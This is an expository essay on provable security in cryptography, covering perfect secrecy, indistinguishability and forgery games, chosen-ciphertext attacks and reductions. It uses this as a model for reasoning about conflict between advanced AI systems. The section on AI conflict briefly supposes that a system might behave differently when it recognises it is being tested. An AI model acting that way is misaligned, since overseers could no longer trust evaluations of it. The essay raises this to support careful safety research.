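# Provable security in cryptography as a precedent for reasoning about stronger adversaries

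## The problem of making claims about a stronger opponent

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping information secret and authentic when someone hostile has access to the channel that carries it. Since the late 1970s, many cryptographers have used a method called provable security. They specify what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack, then prove that any such attack would also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long tried and failed to solve. The method matters outside cryptography because it lets people make justified claims about an opponent who may be cleverer than they are. Theorists who study how advanced AI systems might bargain with, threaten or fight one another also need to make such claims, and they have much less to observe than cryptographers do.

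The designer of a cipher (a procedure for scrambling messages) has to vouch for it for decades after publishing it, against people with more skill, time and machinery. Testing helps less here than in most engineering. If a hundred experts attack a cipher and fail, the designer learns only that those experts could not break it. Another attacker may succeed and keep quiet, because users who hear of a break switch to another cipher.

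A stronger opponent may reveal very little about what it can do, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) shows. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, yet the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. He presumes that eight decades of work have produced something, which is sensible, but the public record fits great success about as well as it fits very little. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and they did not name any algorithms. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

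*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes an NSA warning that adversaries already collect encrypted traffic to decrypt once they have the means. The designer therefore also has to protect today's messages against the attackers of 2040 and whatever mathematics they have by then.

### A guarantee against unlimited power

The one-time pad is a cipher that avoids this problem. Sender and receiver share a *key*, which is secret information that the eavesdropper lacks. For the one-time pad, the key is a string of random letters as long as the message, and they use it only once. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, analysed the cipher in a classified report of 1945 and then publicly in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Diffie (2015), one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, traces both the 1949 paper and Shannon's work on information theory to that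 report.

To encrypt the message YES with the key QBX, the sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds the message and key letter by letter, and subtracts 26 whenever a sum passes 25. Y (24) plus Q (16) gives 40, which becomes 14, or O. The other two letters come out as F and P, so the sender transmits OFP. The receiver subtracts QBX and reads YES.

Now give the eavesdropper a computer of unlimited speed. She tries all 17,576 possible three-letter keys on OFP. The key QBX yields YES, the key BFR yields NAY, and every other three-letter string turns up exactly once as well. Since the sender chose the key at random, each of these keys was equally likely, and nothing in OFP favours one message over another. In symbols, for a message *m* of *n* letters and a ciphertext *c* (the scrambled text), exactly one key turns *m* into *c*, so

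Pr[*c* | *m*] = 1/26ⁿ for every *m*, and by Bayes' rule Pr[*m* | *c*] = Pr[*m*].

If an eavesdropper thought the message was 80 per cent likely to be YES before she intercepted it, she should still think so afterwards. Shannon called this property perfect secrecy. The argument doesn't depend on her intelligence or equipment, so it holds however much either improves.

Shannon's theorem covers only the secrecy of the one-time pad, which gives no protection against forgery. An eavesdropper who knows that the message is YES, and who can alter it in transit, can replace the ciphertext OFP with DBV. The receiver will then subtract the key, QBX, and read NAY.

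Perfect secrecy requires a random key as long as the message. Two people who want to exchange a terabyte in perfect secrecy must first have exchanged a terabyte of random letters by some route they already trust. They cannot reuse the key, because subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages, from which a codebreaker can often recover both. History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* records that Shannon proved every theoretically unbreakable cipher has the same requirements as the one-time pad. The core of the argument is that a cipher with fewer keys than possible messages lets an eavesdropper rule some messages out. If a cipher has only 1,000 keys for the 17,576 possible three-letter messages, an eavesdropper who decrypts with every key gets at most 1,000 candidates. She can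 rule out at least 16,576 messages, so the secrecy is not perfect.

### What the rest of cryptography has to assume

Nobody can deliver a terabyte of key to everyone who opens a web page, so nearly all working cryptography uses short keys and offers a weaker guarantee, that breaking the system would take too much work. In the standard textbook *Cryptography*, Stinson (1995) suggests calling a system computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least some number *N* of operations. A common key length today is 128 bits (binary digits), which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

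Trying every key is only one algorithm, though, and Stinson's definition concerns the best possible one, including any that nobody has devised yet. No one has proved, for any short-key cipher in wide use, that all such algorithms are slow. The obstacle is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which has been open for 55 years. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate it with a Sudoku, which can take an afternoon to fill in but only seconds to check. A guessed key is also quick to check, since one can decrypt with it and see whether the result makes sense. If P equalled NP, there would therefore be a quick way to find keys too, at least in the mathematician's sense of quick. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the American standards institute NIST,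 told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would then be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

So an unconditional proof that a short-key cipher is secure would also prove that P differs from NP. But a proof that P differs from NP would not be enough to prove such a cipher secure, because it would show only that some instances of some problems are hard, while a cipher needs nearly all the instances it generates at random to be hard.

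Cryptographers deal with this by making conditional claims. They assume that a particular problem is hard, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and prove that the cipher is secure if the assumption is true. The proof is a reduction, an algorithm that would turn any successful attack into a solution of the hard problem. To state such claims exactly, they need to define "too much work". They describe a system by a number *n*, roughly the length of its key in bits, and call an algorithm *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Doubling *n* from 128 to 256 means that an *n*³ algorithm takes eight times as long, while a search through all 2ⁿ keys takes 2¹²⁸ times as long. A probability is *negligible* if it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of *n*. The chance of guessing a key, 1/2ⁿ, is negligible in this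 sense. An attacker with a negligible chance of success on each attempt still has a negligible chance after repeating the attempt as often as an efficient algorithm allows.

A typical security claim is that, if the assumption holds, no efficient algorithm breaks the scheme with more than negligible probability. This includes efficient algorithms that nobody has thought of yet. A cleverer attacker may find a better algorithm, but the claim already covers it if it is efficient, so a cryptographer can hope to say something true about attackers more skilled than they are.

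Cryptographers also use "broken" in a technical sense that regularly causes alarm. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, notes that they call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the weakness against a working system. An attack that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps on a cipher meant to withstand 2¹²⁸ counts as a break, even though it is far too slow to use in practice.

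In *public-key encryption* the receiver has two keys, a public one that anyone may use to encrypt and a private one that decrypts. In a toy version of the RSA system, the receiver publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 private. To send the message 4, a stranger raises it to the third power, getting 64, and sends the remainder on division by 33, which is 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private 7, so the real system replaces 33 with a number of more than 600 digits. It also adds random padding to the message.

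A *digital signature* uses the same two keys in the opposite order. The owner of the private key raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16. Anyone can cube 16, divide by 33 and get a remainder of 4, which shows that someone holding the private key approved the message 4.

Real signatures cover a digest of the document, produced by a *hash function*, rather than the document itself. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same output or, given only the output, recover an unpredictable input. A predictable input can be found by guessing, even if the hash function is sound. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that on 29 November 2026 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted the hash of the title of an unreleased Anthropic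 paper, presumably to show later that he had known it. By the next morning someone had recovered the title from the hash. Hoskinson had mixed no random text into the input, so anyone could hash plausible titles until the output matched.

### Conflict between systems that nobody can test

Some AI safety researchers study what might happen when advanced AI systems, acting for different companies or governments or for aims of their own, want the same thing. They try to work out when such systems would make a deal, and when one would threaten another and carry out the threat. Their theories lack direct tests. The systems do not exist yet, and no one can check in advance whether results from present-day models will hold for much more capable successors. Nor can anyone stage a conflict with enormous stakes, change one condition and run it again. A system might also behave differently if it recognises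 that it is being tested. Cryptographers are better placed because a cipher exists before anyone relies on it, and anyone can try to break it in the meantime.

The theorists do have game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on the choices of others. A small example illustrates its basic terms. Two AI systems, A and B, compete for a resource worth 10. Each can arm, which reduces its payoff by 3, or refrain. If both make the same choice, they split the resource equally. If only one arms, it takes the whole resource. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

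| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| A arms | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B are the *players*, and the numbers are their *payoffs*, which measure how much each player values an outcome. If B refrains, A gets 7 by arming and 5 by refraining. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 0 by refraining. Refraining is therefore a *strictly dominated action* for A, meaning that it is worse than arming whatever B does. B's payoffs are symmetric, so both arm and each gets 2. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing only its own action. Each would get 5 if both refrained, so moving to that outcome would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves no player worse off and at least one better off. The central puzzle of rationalist bargaining theory, the study of how rational parties come to fight costly wars, is why players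 who can see such an improvement fail to agree on it.

Because the assumptions are explicit, readers can check how much the conclusion depends on each. Let arming reduce a system's payoff by *c*. Arming is the better choice against an opponent who refrains if 10 − *c* is more than 5, and against an opponent who arms if 5 − *c* is more than 0. Arming therefore dominates when *c* is below 5, and refraining dominates when *c* is above 5. Someone who doubts the prediction of an arms race can say which assumption they doubt, such as that *c* is below 5 or that neither system could commit beforehand to refrain.

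Suppose instead that arming again subtracts 3 from a system's payoff, but a clash between two armed systems subtracts a further 4 from each, so that the bottom-right cell is −2, −2. No action is now strictly dominated. There are two Nash equilibria in which each player settles on a single action, and in both of them one system arms while the other gives way. The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium occurs, and if each system expects the other to yield, both arm and both lose. To predict the outcome, a theorist has to add a behavioural assumption, a stated premise about how the players choose. The prediction then depends on that assumption, just as a cipher's security proof can depend on the assumption that factoring is hard. The behavioural assumption has been tested far less, because generations of mathematicians have tried to factor large numbers quickly, but nobody has observed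 a superhuman AI system deciding whether to back down.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, compared proofs about AI systems with security proofs in cryptography some years ago. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* describes security proofs as conditional and fallible, and argues that proofs about an AI system would be too. It argues that they would still justify more confidence than one could otherwise have, and would complement testing. MIRI was considering the safety of a single system, which its builders could at least examine. Nobody can test a conflict between several systems that do not yet exist, so the question is whether stating assumptions and proving what follows from them can substitute for testing.

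## Defining the attacker and what counts as a break

To prove anything about an adversary, meaning any algorithm that tries to break a scheme, cryptographers need a description of it that is exact enough to calculate with. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide this description into the adversary's goal, its ways of interacting with the system and its computing power. The *adversary model* lists what the adversary can see, query, alter and compute. The definition also needs a measure of success, because blind guesses are sometimes right.

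A break is surprisingly hard to define. Defining it as finding the key is too narrow, because a "cipher" that sent every message unscrambled would count as secure, since it never reveals its key. Defining it as recovering the message is also too narrow, because partial information can be valuable. Bellare and Rogaway's *Symmetric Encryption* describes an investor who sends a broker a string of bits, one for each stock, with 1 for buy and 0 for sell. An eavesdropper who learns only the first bit knows what the investor is doing with the first stock, and one who learns only the sum of the bits knows how many stocks he is buying, though neither has recovered the message. But requiring that the eavesdropper know nothing about the message is too strict, because she often knows something before she intercepts it, such as that it is in English.

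*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) introduced a definition that avoids these problems. Under this definition, called *semantic security*, the ciphertext must not help an attacker efficiently compute anything about the message that she couldn't have computed without it. If 70 per cent of the investor's orders are to buy, an eavesdropper who always guesses "buy" is right 70 per cent of the time, and seeing the ciphertext must not let her do noticeably better. One of the paper's applications was playing cards over the telephone, where a scheme that leaks even the colour of a card spoils the game. Semantic security is Shannon's perfect secrecy restricted to attackers with limited computing power.

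Semantic security is hard to check directly because it covers every fact an attacker might want to learn about the message and every probability distribution the message might come from. Goldwasser and Micali therefore gave a second definition that is easier to work with, and proved that any scheme meeting it is also semantically secure.

### The indistinguishability game

In the 1984 version, one algorithm searches for a pair of messages and another, the line-tapper, tries to tell their encryptions apart. Cryptographers now usually describe this as a *security game* between a challenger and a single adversary. For public-key encryption it runs as follows:

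1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, *m*₀ and *m*₁.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin to get a bit *b*, encrypts *m*_b and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The adversary outputs a guess *b*′, and wins if *b*′ = *b*.

The adversary chooses the messages because a real attacker may already know nearly everything about what the sender wrote. An adversary that guesses at random wins half the time, so cryptographers measure its *advantage*, which is how far it beats blind guessing, on a scale from 0 to 1:

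Adv(*A*) = 2 · Pr[*b*′ = *b*] − 1 = Pr[*b*′ = 1 | *b* = 1] − Pr[*b*′ = 1 | *b* = 0].

Suppose an adversary outputs 1 60 per cent of the time when *b* is 1 and 50 per cent of the time when *b* is 0. Its advantage is the difference, 0.1, and it wins 55 per cent of its games. An adversary that always outputs 1 is right whenever *b* is 1, but its advantage is 0 because its output does not depend on *b*. The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage.

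An adversary can always win this game against the toy RSA system from the previous section, which has public numbers 33 and 3. The adversary chooses the messages 4 and 5 and encrypts both with the public key. Dividing 4³ by 33 leaves a remainder of 31, and dividing 5³ by 33 leaves 26. The adversary then checks which of these two numbers the challenger sent. Its advantage is 1, and it doesn't need to factor 33. The same attack works against every deterministic public-key scheme, meaning one that always encrypts a given message to the same ciphertext. It would work in practice against anyone who used such a scheme to send an encrypted yes or no.

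In a shared-key cipher the adversary cannot encrypt for itself, so the game provides an *oracle*, a service it can query but not look inside. Bellare and Rogaway let the adversary submit pairs of messages to an oracle that always encrypts the left message or always the right one. Against a deterministic cipher, the adversary submits (*X*, *Y*) and then (*Y*, *Y*). If the two ciphertexts match, the oracle is encrypting the right-hand messages. This attack works however strong the cipher is in other respects. In practice, an eavesdropper could notice that today's order to a broker is the same as yesterday's.

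Encryption therefore has to involve chance, or at least a counter that changes from message to message. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts one bit at a time. In a toy version, the receiver publishes the modulus 33 and the number 2. To send a 0, the sender picks a random number *x* that shares no factor with 33 and sends the remainder of *x*² on division by 33. To send a 1, the sender sends the remainder of 2*x*² instead. With *x* = 5 the ciphertext is 25 for a 0 and 17 for a 1, and with *x* = 7 it is 16 for a 0 and 32 for a 1. The receiver knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and divides the ciphertext by 3. A remainder of 1 means the bit was 0, and a remainder of 2 means it was 1. Goldwasser and Micali assumed that when the numbers are large, it is hard to tell the two kinds of ciphertext apart without knowing the factors. Encrypting both candidate messages no longer helps an attacker, because each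 bit then has an enormous number of possible ciphertexts. The scheme is wasteful because each bit of the message becomes a number as long as the modulus.

One reason to accept that this game captures secrecy is that it also rules out more obvious failures, such as an attacker recovering the whole message. Suppose some algorithm *B* can recover a random message of *k* bits from its ciphertext with probability *p*. Bellare and Rogaway use *B* to build an adversary that picks two random messages, submits them, passes the resulting ciphertext to *B*, and outputs 1 if *B* returns *m*₁. That happens with probability *p* when *b* is 1, and with probability at most 1/2ᵏ when *b* is 0, because *B* then has no information about *m*₁. The adversary's advantage is therefore at least *p* − 1/2ᵏ, so if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage, no efficient algorithm recovers long messages either.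 Similar arguments apply to recovering the sum of the message's bits or its last bit. Bellare and Rogaway concede that the definition also rules out some schemes whose weakness would do little harm, and they prefer to err in that direction.

The definition requires both messages to have the same length because longer messages generally produce longer ciphertexts, and the adversary could otherwise win by submitting one short message and one long one. A scheme can therefore meet the definition even if an eavesdropper learns how much the parties are sending.

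### Attackers who can obtain decryptions

Goldwasser and Micali's line-tapper only listens. On a network, an attacker can also send ciphertexts and watch how the receiver reacts. To model this, cryptographers add a decryption oracle to the game, which decrypts any ciphertext the adversary submits except the challenge ciphertext. The adversary may query the oracle both before and after it receives the challenge, and may choose each query based on earlier answers. If every efficient adversary still has a negligible advantage, the scheme is secure against *adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack*.

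This change makes Goldwasser and Micali's scheme insecure. Suppose the challenge is 32. The adversary multiplies it by 4 to get 128, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 33. Since 29 is different from the challenge, the oracle must decrypt it, and it returns 1. Multiplying by a square number such as 4 never changes the hidden bit, so the challenge was also an encryption of 1. The adversary wins every time, even though the assumption behind the scheme is as sound as before.

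For some years this problem seemed theoretical, since no sensible receiver decrypts messages for strangers. *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption*, a later paper, remarks that people generally regarded active attackers that way. In 1998 Bleichenbacher showed, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, that an attacker could succeed with much less information than full decryptions. The PKCS #1 standard required the sender to put the message in a block with a fixed opening and random padding before encrypting it. A receiver that reacted differently to badly formatted blocks revealed one bit of information about every ciphertext it received. SSL 3.0, which protected web traffic at the time, was open to the attack.

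The attack works because an attacker can multiply the message inside an RSA ciphertext by a number she chooses, without knowing the message. In the toy system, multiplying the ciphertext 31 by 2³ gives 248, which leaves 17 on division by 33, and 17 decrypts to 8, twice the original message, 4. She records a ciphertext from the network, multiplies it in this way for many different values of *s* and sends each result to the server. Whenever the server accepts the format, she knows that *s* times the message, after reduction, begins with the prescribed opening and so lies in a narrow known range. Each acceptance rules out more candidates until one remains. A few hundred thousand ciphertexts are enough to recover a message. Koblitz and Menezes describe a related attack that Manger published in 2001 on a version of RSA-OAEP, another way of padding RSA messages. Later researchers used similar leaks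 to attack TLS, the successor to SSL.

The decryption oracle gives the adversary far more than these servers revealed, so the designer doesn't have to predict which part of a decrypted message will leak. A scheme that withstands the full oracle also withstands any receiver whose visible behaviour depends only on the output of decryption.

### Forging a signature

Signatures need a different goal because the attacker wants to forge a signature rather than read a secret message. In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) complained that people called signature schemes secure without specifying the kind of attack. They ranked attacks by how much the attacker gets to see. In the weakest, she has only the public key. In a stronger attack, she also sees signatures on messages she did not choose. In the strongest, she can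 have the signer sign whatever she likes, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures. They also ranked breaks, from computing the private key down to *existential forgery*, which is producing a valid signature on at least one new message, even a meaningless one.

Their definition combines the strongest attack with the least ambitious break. Written as a game:

1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one.
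2. The adversary asks for signatures on messages *m*₁, …, *m*_q, choosing each one after seeing the answers to the last.
3. The adversary outputs a message *m*\* and a signature *s*\*. It wins if *s*\* is valid for *m*\* and *m*\* was not among its requests.

The adversary's advantage is its probability of winning, because a blind guess at a signature almost never works. The scheme is *existentially unforgeable* under adaptive chosen-message attack if that probability is negligible for every efficient adversary.

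An adversary can immediately forge toy RSA signatures with modulus 33 and public exponent 3. It picks 5 as a signature and cubes it, which leaves a remainder of 26 on division by 33, so 5 is a valid signature on 26. The adversary can't choose the message this way, but it can if it first requests two signatures. To forge a signature on 8, it asks for signatures on 2 and 4 and receives 29 and 16. Their product, 464, leaves a remainder of 2, and 2³ is 8, so 2 is a valid signature on 8. Signing a digest of the document is meant to prevent both forgeries, because the adversary would also need to find a document whose digest is the number it has a signature for.

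Requests of this kind are realistic. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a notary public, who has to sign almost any document a client brings. They also discuss a scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979, in which the signature on a number is its square root modulo a public number that only the signer can factor. Forging a signature on a message fixed in advance is as hard as factoring if the attacker sees only signatures on messages she did not choose.

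An attacker who can choose a message for the signer to sign can recover the private key. Suppose the public number is 33 and the private key is its factors. The attacker squares 5 and asks for a signature on 25. The square roots of 25 modulo 33 are 5, 16, 17 and 28, and the signer cannot know which one she started from. If the signer returns 16, she adds 5 to get 21, which shares the factor 3 with 33. The answer 17 also reveals a factor, so the attack works half the time. The proof about forgery was correct for the attacker it described, but it did not cover attackers who choose what gets signed, as a notary's clients do.

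The 1988 definition became standard, although cryptographers later found that it leaves out some attacks, such as creating a new key under which somebody else's signature is valid.

### Any efficient algorithm, and a public design

The games specify what the adversary receives and what it has to produce, but not how it gets from one to the other. A security claim has the form "for every efficient algorithm *A*, the advantage of *A* is negligible". If a designer instead listed the known codebreaking techniques and showed that each one fails, the result would hold only until somebody found another technique. *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026), the opening slides for Goldwasser's current MIT course on the subject, recommends the same approach of preparing for the adversary's worst-case strategy while assuming a limit on its computing time. A designer who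 does this has to bound the adversary's resources but doesn't have to predict what it will do.

The claim also fixes the scheme before the attacker, so *A* can be any algorithm, including one built to attack only this scheme. Some cryptographers work with a simpler formal system, in which ciphertexts are symbols and the attacker may apply only a fixed list of operations, such as decrypting with a key she already holds. This makes proofs much easier, but a real attacker might do something that isn't on the list. Abadi and Rogaway (2000) proved that, for shared-key encryption, secrecy results from such a system also hold against attackers who can run any efficient algorithm. Their theorem requires sufficiently strong encryption and excludes certain cycles, such as a key encrypted under itself.

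*A* can be any algorithm, including one that contains a full description of the scheme, so the definition has *Kerckhoffs's principle* built in. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist, wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtains the whole system apart from the key. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) already specified an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm. In practice, thousands of people may handle the equipment or software, and any of them can leak the design, which is much slower and more expensive to replace than a key. One can also calculate the chance of guessing a key, because it has a known number of equally likely values, but nobody can calculate the chance that an enemy has worked out or stolen a design. Publishing the design also lets outside experts look for mistakes.

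### Asymptotic and concrete claims

"Efficient" and "negligible" describe what happens as the key length *n* grows, so claims that use them are *asymptotic*. They don't specify how long the key has to be before the advantage becomes small. Such a claim could be true of a scheme that a laptop can break at every key length used in practice.

A *concrete* claim includes numbers. A scheme is (*t*, *q*, ε)-secure if no adversary that runs for at most *t* steps and makes at most *q* queries has an advantage above ε. (Koblitz and Menezes write the chance of winning as ½ + ε, which is an advantage of 2ε on the scale used here.) In any sensible claim, ε is at least the chance of finding the key by testing as many keys as *t* steps allow.

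The number of queries can matter as much as the running time. A cipher can imitate the one-time pad by computing a fresh pad for each message from the shared key and a random *n*-bit number. If two messages get the same random number, they get the same pad, and an eavesdropper can subtract one ciphertext from the other to cancel the pad. After *q* messages, the chance of a repeat is roughly *q*²/2ⁿ⁺¹, as long as that figure is small. Because this chance is asymptotically negligible, the cipher can still meet an asymptotic definition of security despite the repeats. With 64-bit random numbers, though, the chance reaches 3 per cent after about a billion messages and 40 per cent after four billion. With 128-bit numbers, the chance after four billion messages is below 10⁻¹⁹.

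*A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) compared four definitions of security for shared-key encryption. A scheme that meets one of them asymptotically meets them all, but some give stronger concrete guarantees than others. For instance, if an adversary's advantage is at most 2⁻⁴⁰ with one challenge, the general argument allows an advantage of up to *q* · 2⁻⁴⁰ with *q* challenges. For a million challenges that is about one in a million, which may be too high for a bank. This loss doesn't appear in an asymptotic claim, because a negligible quantity multiplied by any fixed power of *n* is still negligible.

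### Comparison with an ideal service

Encryption and signatures have fairly simple goals, but a list of everything that must not happen in an auction or an election would be long and probably incomplete. Cryptographers instead describe an ideal version of the task, in which all the participants give their inputs to a perfectly trustworthy party, who computes the results and returns them. A *protocol*, meaning a set of programs that the participants run while exchanging messages, is secure if an attacker can do no more damage to it than to the ideal version.

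Early definitions of this kind considered one protocol running alone. Canetti, in *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols*, shows how misleading this can be. He takes a sound protocol by which two parties agree on a secret key and adds an instruction to reply "yes" to any message containing the correct key and "no" to any other. When the protocol runs alone, the addition is harmless, because an outsider would have to guess a long random key to get a "yes".

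Suppose the parties then use the key as a one-time pad. In the previous section's example, the sender encrypted YES with the key QBX and transmitted OFP. An eavesdropper who knows that the message is either YES or NAY subtracts YES from OFP, gets QBX and sends QBX to one of the parties. From the reply "yes", she learns both the message and the key. If the message had been NAY, the reply would have been "no", and she would have learned that the message was NAY. The one-time pad is perfectly secret and the key agreement was secure by itself, but the combination is insecure.

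Canetti also describes a sealed-bid auction in which each bidder publishes a *commitment*, a scrambled version of the bid that hides the amount and that the bidder can later open in only one way. In one well-known commitment scheme, anyone can multiply a rival's commitment by a public number to get a commitment to the rival's bid plus one. Once the rival opens the original, the cheating bidder can open his own and win. The scheme still meets the definition of a commitment, because the cheater doesn't learn the rival's bid before it is opened or change his own. But the auction also needs the bids to be independent of each other, which the definition doesn't require.

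To deal with such cases, Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, adds an algorithm called the environment, which stands for everything outside the protocol, including its users and any other protocols on the network. The environment supplies the inputs, sees the outputs and can talk to the adversary at any moment. Its task is to tell whether it is dealing with the real protocol or the ideal service. The protocol π is secure if, for every efficient adversary *A* against it, there is an efficient adversary *S* against the ideal service *F* such that, for every efficient environment *E*,

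| Pr[*E* outputs 1 with π and *A*] − Pr[*E* outputs 1 with *F* and *S*] |

is negligible. This has the same shape as the advantage in the indistinguishability game, with the real and ideal worlds in place of the two messages.

The copied bid fails this test. An ideal commitment service keeps each bid secret until the bidder opens it, so *S* has nothing to copy, and the environment can tell the two worlds apart by checking whether one bid follows the other. Canetti proved that protocols that pass stay secure when run beside any number of others, including protocols designed later, a property he calls *universal composability*. A designer can then analyse a large system piece by piece, replacing each finished piece with its ideal version when analysing the rest.

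The stronger definition is also much harder to satisfy. For many tasks, including two-party commitment, no protocol meets it unless the participants start with a trusted set-up, such as a random string that all of them can see and none of them chose.

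## Turning any attack into a solution to a hard problem

A security claim covers every efficient algorithm, and nobody can test them all. Cryptographers therefore use a *reduction*, which runs any successful attacker as a subroutine to solve a problem they assume to be hard. If that problem has no efficient solution, no efficient attacker can succeed.

The reduction treats the attacker as a black box. It supplies the attacker's inputs, answers its queries and reads its output, but doesn't depend on how the attacker works internally. A cryptographer can therefore prove limits on what an opponent can do without understanding the opponent's methods. She may not know how to break the scheme, and might not be able to follow an attack if someone explained it, but she can show that anyone who had one could also solve the hard problem.

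Running the game is difficult because the reduction has to imitate the challenger without having the private key. The imitation has to be close because the attacker's success rate applies only to the real game. The reduction can't be given the key because the hard problem usually amounts to finding it or doing something that requires it.

### ElGamal encryption

Taher ElGamal published a public-key encryption scheme in 1985 whose proof is short enough to give in full. A toy version uses the powers of 2 modulo 23, which are

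1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12

and then repeat, because 2¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1. These eleven numbers form a *group*: multiplying or dividing any two of them modulo 23 gives another number on the list. Real systems use groups with about 2²⁵⁶ elements or more.

The receiver picks a secret exponent, say 3, and publishes 2³ = 8. To send the message 6, the sender picks a random exponent, say 4, and transmits 2⁴ = 16 along with the message multiplied by a mask. The mask is the remainder when 8⁴ is divided by 23, which is 2, so the masked message is 6 × 2 = 12. The receiver computes the same mask from 16³, which also leaves remainder 2, and divides 12 by it to recover 6. In general, with secret exponents *x* and *y* and a starting number *g*, both parties compute the mask *g*ˣʸ.

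An eavesdropper sees *g*ˣ and *g*ʸ but neither exponent. The *decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption* is that, in a large enough group, she cannot efficiently tell the mask from a random element. To state this as a game, a challenger picks *x* and *y* at random and hands over three group elements (*U*, *V*, *W*), where *U* = *g*ˣ, *V* = *g*ʸ, and *W* is either *g*ˣʸ or a random element. The advantage of an algorithm *D* is

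Pr[*D* outputs 1 | *W* = *g*ˣʸ] − Pr[*D* outputs 1 | *W* random].

In the toy group, (8, 16, 2) is a genuine triple and (8, 16, 13) is not.

Now suppose some adversary has advantage ε against ElGamal in the indistinguishability game of the previous section. The reduction *D* receives a triple (*U*, *V*, *W*) and does the following:

1. It gives *U* to the adversary as the public key.
2. The adversary returns two messages, *m*₀ and *m*₁.
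3. *D* flips a coin to get a bit *b* and sends the adversary the ciphertext (*V*, *W* · *m*_b).
4. The adversary returns a guess *b*′. *D* outputs 1 if *b*′ = *b*, and 0 otherwise.

If *W* is *g*ˣʸ, then *U* is an ordinary public key and (*V*, *W* · *m*_b) is an ordinary encryption of *m*_b. *D* therefore reproduces the real game exactly, without having *x* or *y*, so the adversary wins with probability ½ + ε/2.

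If *W* is random, it hides the message as a one-time pad would, because exactly one value of *W* fits each possible message. The adversary then has no information about *b* and wins with probability ½. So

Adv(*D*) = (½ + ε/2) − ½ = ε/2.

*D* takes barely longer to run than the adversary, since it adds only a coin flip and a multiplication. If no efficient algorithm has an advantage above δ against the Diffie-Hellman problem, no efficient adversary has an advantage above 2δ against ElGamal.

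Even a slight weakness in the encryption would let *D* solve the problem reliably. An adversary that wins 55 per cent of its games makes *D* output 1 on 55 per cent of genuine triples and 50 per cent of random ones. Anyone can convert one triple into many fresh triples of the same kind, so *D* can run the test on 4,000 of them and classify the original as genuine if more than 52.5 per cent of the outputs are 1. It will be wrong less than once in a thousand attempts.

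The proof also shows that an implementer must ensure messages belong to the group, because the one-time-pad step works only if both of the adversary's messages do. Suppose the adversary submits 6, which is in the toy group, and 5, which isn't. Multiplying by a mask from the group doesn't change whether a number is in the group. The adversary can therefore always tell which message the challenger encrypted by raising the second number in the ciphertext to the eleventh power, which gives 1 for numbers in the group and 22 for the others.

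The proof covers only eavesdroppers. *D* could not answer decryption queries, because it has no private key. No cleverer reduction could fix this, because an attacker who can obtain decryptions can recover the message by doubling the second number of the ciphertext, asking for the decryption of the result and halving the answer.

### Signing without the private key

That difficulty is unavoidable for signature schemes, because the standard security definition lets a forger request signatures on messages it chooses, and the reduction has to produce valid ones without the signing key.

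Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, did this by idealising the hash function. Their signature scheme, now known as *Full Domain Hash* (FDH), hashes a message *M* to a number *H*(*M*) that can lie anywhere in the range of RSA, then applies the private RSA operation. With public modulus *N* and exponent 3, a signature *s* on *M* is valid if *s*³ leaves the remainder *H*(*M*) when divided by *N*. The hardness assumption is that no efficient algorithm, given *N* and a random number *y*, can find the cube root of *y* modulo *N*.

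In the *random oracle model*, the proof replaces the hash function with a truly random function that everyone can query, including the adversary. This function works like a box containing a table that starts empty. When someone submits a new string, the box draws a random number, records it in the table and returns it. When someone submits an old string, the box returns the number already recorded. The reduction simulates the box, so it can choose the hash values itself as long as they look random to the forger.

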